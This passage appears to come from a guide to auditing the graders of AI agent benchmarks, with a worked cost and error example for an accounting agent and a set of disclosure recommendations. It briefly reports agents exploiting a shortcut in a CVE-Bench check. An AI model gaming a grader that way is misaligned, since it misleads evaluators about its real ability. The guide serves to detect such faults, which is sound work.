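A 0% pass rate is always a good reason to re-run the reference solution and compare the instructions with the tests before concluding that the task is too hard. An agent that succeeds in 3% of trials has about a 95% chance of passing at least once in 100. Anthropic says a task is most likely broken if a leading model never passes it in 100 trials. That is probably too strong for a benchmark designed to be extremely hard, because most of the Terminal-Bench 3 tasks that no agent had honestly passed showed no clear fault.

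A 100% pass rate on a task that should be difficult is just as suspicious. Zhu and colleagues found one of the faults in CVE-Bench because agents kept passing the check for a particular attack, and that check turned out to have a shortcut.

### When to repeat the checks

It is most important to repeat these checks when a new model arrives, because a grader's good results on earlier models' work are weak evidence that it will grade the new model accurately, as the Center for AI Safety found with its judge. An evaluator should draw a fresh audit sample from the new model's trials and look especially closely at the ones the grader passed.

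Other changes call for narrower checks:

- After a change to the tests or rubric, run all the known correct and incorrect solutions again. Microsoft recommends numbering each version of a rubric and treating it as a new measuring instrument, so old and new scores are not directly comparable.
- After a change to the judge model, its prompt or the way it receives the agent's work, compare its verdicts with people's again.
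- If the task depends on websites or outside software, run the reference solution on a schedule, because these can change without notice.
- If one agent's pass rate suddenly moves, check the environment first. Microsoft's example is a task with a 90% pass rate on Monday and 50% on Friday, which suggests that something around the agent has changed.

Keeping a set of old submissions with agreed verdicts is useful for these occasions. The set should grow whenever someone finds a new kind of grading error.

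### An illustrative budget for 500 trials

Suppose an accounting firm is considering an agent that reconciles clients' monthly accounts and writes a short memo about any discrepancies. The firm runs the agent once on each of 500 past cases with known answers. The results below are invented, but the calculations show what a modest amount of expert time can achieve.

Two accountants write down what counts as success and try the description on a few cases. The firm then tests its graders with reference solutions, empty submissions and deliberately damaged work. When these give the right verdicts, it grades the 500 trials:

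1. Tests check the stated requirements. The spreadsheet must open, the totals must be right and the original ledgers must be unchanged. On 150 trials, at least one test fails.
2. An LLM judge reads the other 350 memos and transcripts. It checks whether each memo explains every discrepancy and whether the records support the explanations. It passes 300 and fails 50, so the automated pass rate is 60%.
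3. Accountants regrade 60 randomly chosen trials, in proportion to the automated results: 36 of the passes and 24 of the failures. They do not see the automated verdicts.

Each review takes half an hour, and an accountant costs $100 an hour. The audit's 60 reviews therefore cost $3,000, compared with $25,000 for reviewing all 500 trials. At the 82 cents per task that Wang and colleagues estimated for OSWorld-Pro, the judge would add about $290. Writing the tests and rubric costs extra, and on a small evaluation it could cost more than the audit.

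| Automated verdict | Trials | Audited | Accepted by accountants | Estimated acceptable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 300 | 36 | 30 | 250 |
| Fail | 200 | 24 | 2 | 17 |
| Total | 500 | 60 | 32 | 267 (53%) |

The firm should report an estimate of 53%, not 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The 60 expert grades alone would have given a margin of about 13 points. A full review would cost roughly eight times as much as the combined approach and reduce the margin from about 9 points to about 4. That might be worthwhile for a close comparison between two agents, but it is unnecessary for discovering that the automated graders are too lenient.

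The audit also gives rough error rates. The graders accepted about 50 of the 233 unacceptable pieces of work (21%) and rejected about 17 of the 267 acceptable ones (6%). The accountants read the six wrongly accepted memos and find that most blame a discrepancy on the wrong invoice. The judge had checked that each memo named an invoice, but not that the invoice was the right one. The firm gives the judge a list of the correct invoices and runs it again.

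It needs a new audit sample because it adjusted the judge to fix errors in the old one. A second audit brings the total to $6,000, still less than a quarter of the cost of a full review. For another $1,000, a second accountant could regrade 20 of the trials, which would show how often the experts disagree with each other.

The firm must next decide whether to send work that passes directly to clients. Suppose it would do so only if at least 95% of passes were acceptable. In the first audit, only 30 out of 36 (83%) were. Even 36 out of 36 would have been weak evidence, since that would happen 16% of the time if the true rate were exactly 95%. The firm would need 59 acceptable memos out of 59 to bring this probability below 5%. For a release decision, it should therefore spend nearly the whole audit on passes. To estimate the agent's overall success rate, it also needs to audit memos that failed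 grading.

### Anthropic's advice and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The accounting firm's procedure follows Anthropic's order of preference: code, then LLM judges, then people. Anthropic writes mainly for teams developing a product. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, giving partial credit and continually revising the tasks. Early improvements to an agent tend to be large, so a small sample is enough to detect them.

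Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items for people who build or assess benchmarks, covering the validity of the tasks and the grading, and the quality of the reporting. It sets requirements for each kind of grader rather than ranking them. Someone who matches strings, for example, has to allow for negation, or a search for "refundable" will accept "not refundable". Someone who uses tests should have people verify them and should measure their quality, for instance by how much of the code they exercise.

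The two sets of advice agree on most points, including clear tasks, reference solutions, isolated environments and protection against cheating. They differ in these places:

- **Change over time.** Anthropic treats an evaluation as something to maintain and extend. The checklist asks for an environment that stays fixed after release, though it also asks for plans to update the tasks. A product team can follow Anthropic, but a public leaderboard needs numbered versions so that scores stay comparable.
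- **Evidence about judges.** Anthropic recommends close calibration with experts, then only occasional human review once the system is robust. The checklist requires documented evidence of the judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and a design that resists manipulation. Occasional review is probably not enough when a new model arrives.
- **Baselines and uncertainty.** The checklist asks for the scores of people and of a trivial agent, along with a measure of statistical significance. Anthropic does not ask for a trivial agent, although running one is among the cheapest checks available.

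Anthropic also recommends a separate judge for each aspect of quality, but the evidence for this is mixed. In tests by the research organisation RAND, LLM judges consistently graded better with a single rubric than with the criteria split up, and their average scoring error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower. RAND also found that itemised lists may help small models, which fits Microsoft's experience. An evaluator who already has an audit sample can try both designs on it, then confirm the better one on fresh trials.

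### What a published score should disclose

Many published scores come with too little information for a reader to judge the grader. When Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, none met all their reporting criteria. A reader needs to know:

- which tests, judge model, prompt and rubric version produced the grade, or who the human reviewers were and how many graded each trial;
- what evidence the grader received, such as the final files, the whole transcript or only the agent's last message;
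- how often it accepted bad work and rejected good work, how large the audit sample was and which agents it came from;
- the margin of error, including uncertainty about the grader as well as chance variation between trials;
- the scores of the reference solution, an agent that does nothing and, where possible, human professionals;
- known faults, their estimated effect on the score and any tasks that the evaluator repaired or left out;
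- whether the model's developer used the same tasks or grader in training.

The logs should support these statements. Kirgis and colleagues recommend recording the grader's input, rubric and decision alongside the agent's work, because an inconsistent judge or a brittle matching rule can otherwise look like a fault in the agent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends keeping the judge's logs, model versions and all settings.

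If all of a benchmark's tests and answers are public, developers can train on them. The checklist recommends making tasks and grading software open, but also guarding against contamination, for example by keeping a private set of tasks. A benchmark's owner can publish the method, some examples and the audit results, and give outside auditors access to the rest.

For the accounting agent's first evaluation, a short disclosure could read: "We estimate that 53% of the agent's work was acceptable (95% interval: 44% to 62%). Tests and an LLM judge passed 60% of 500 trials. Accountants regraded 60 of those trials, one accountant per trial, without seeing the earlier verdicts. They rejected 6 of the 36 trials that had passed and accepted 2 of the 24 that had failed."
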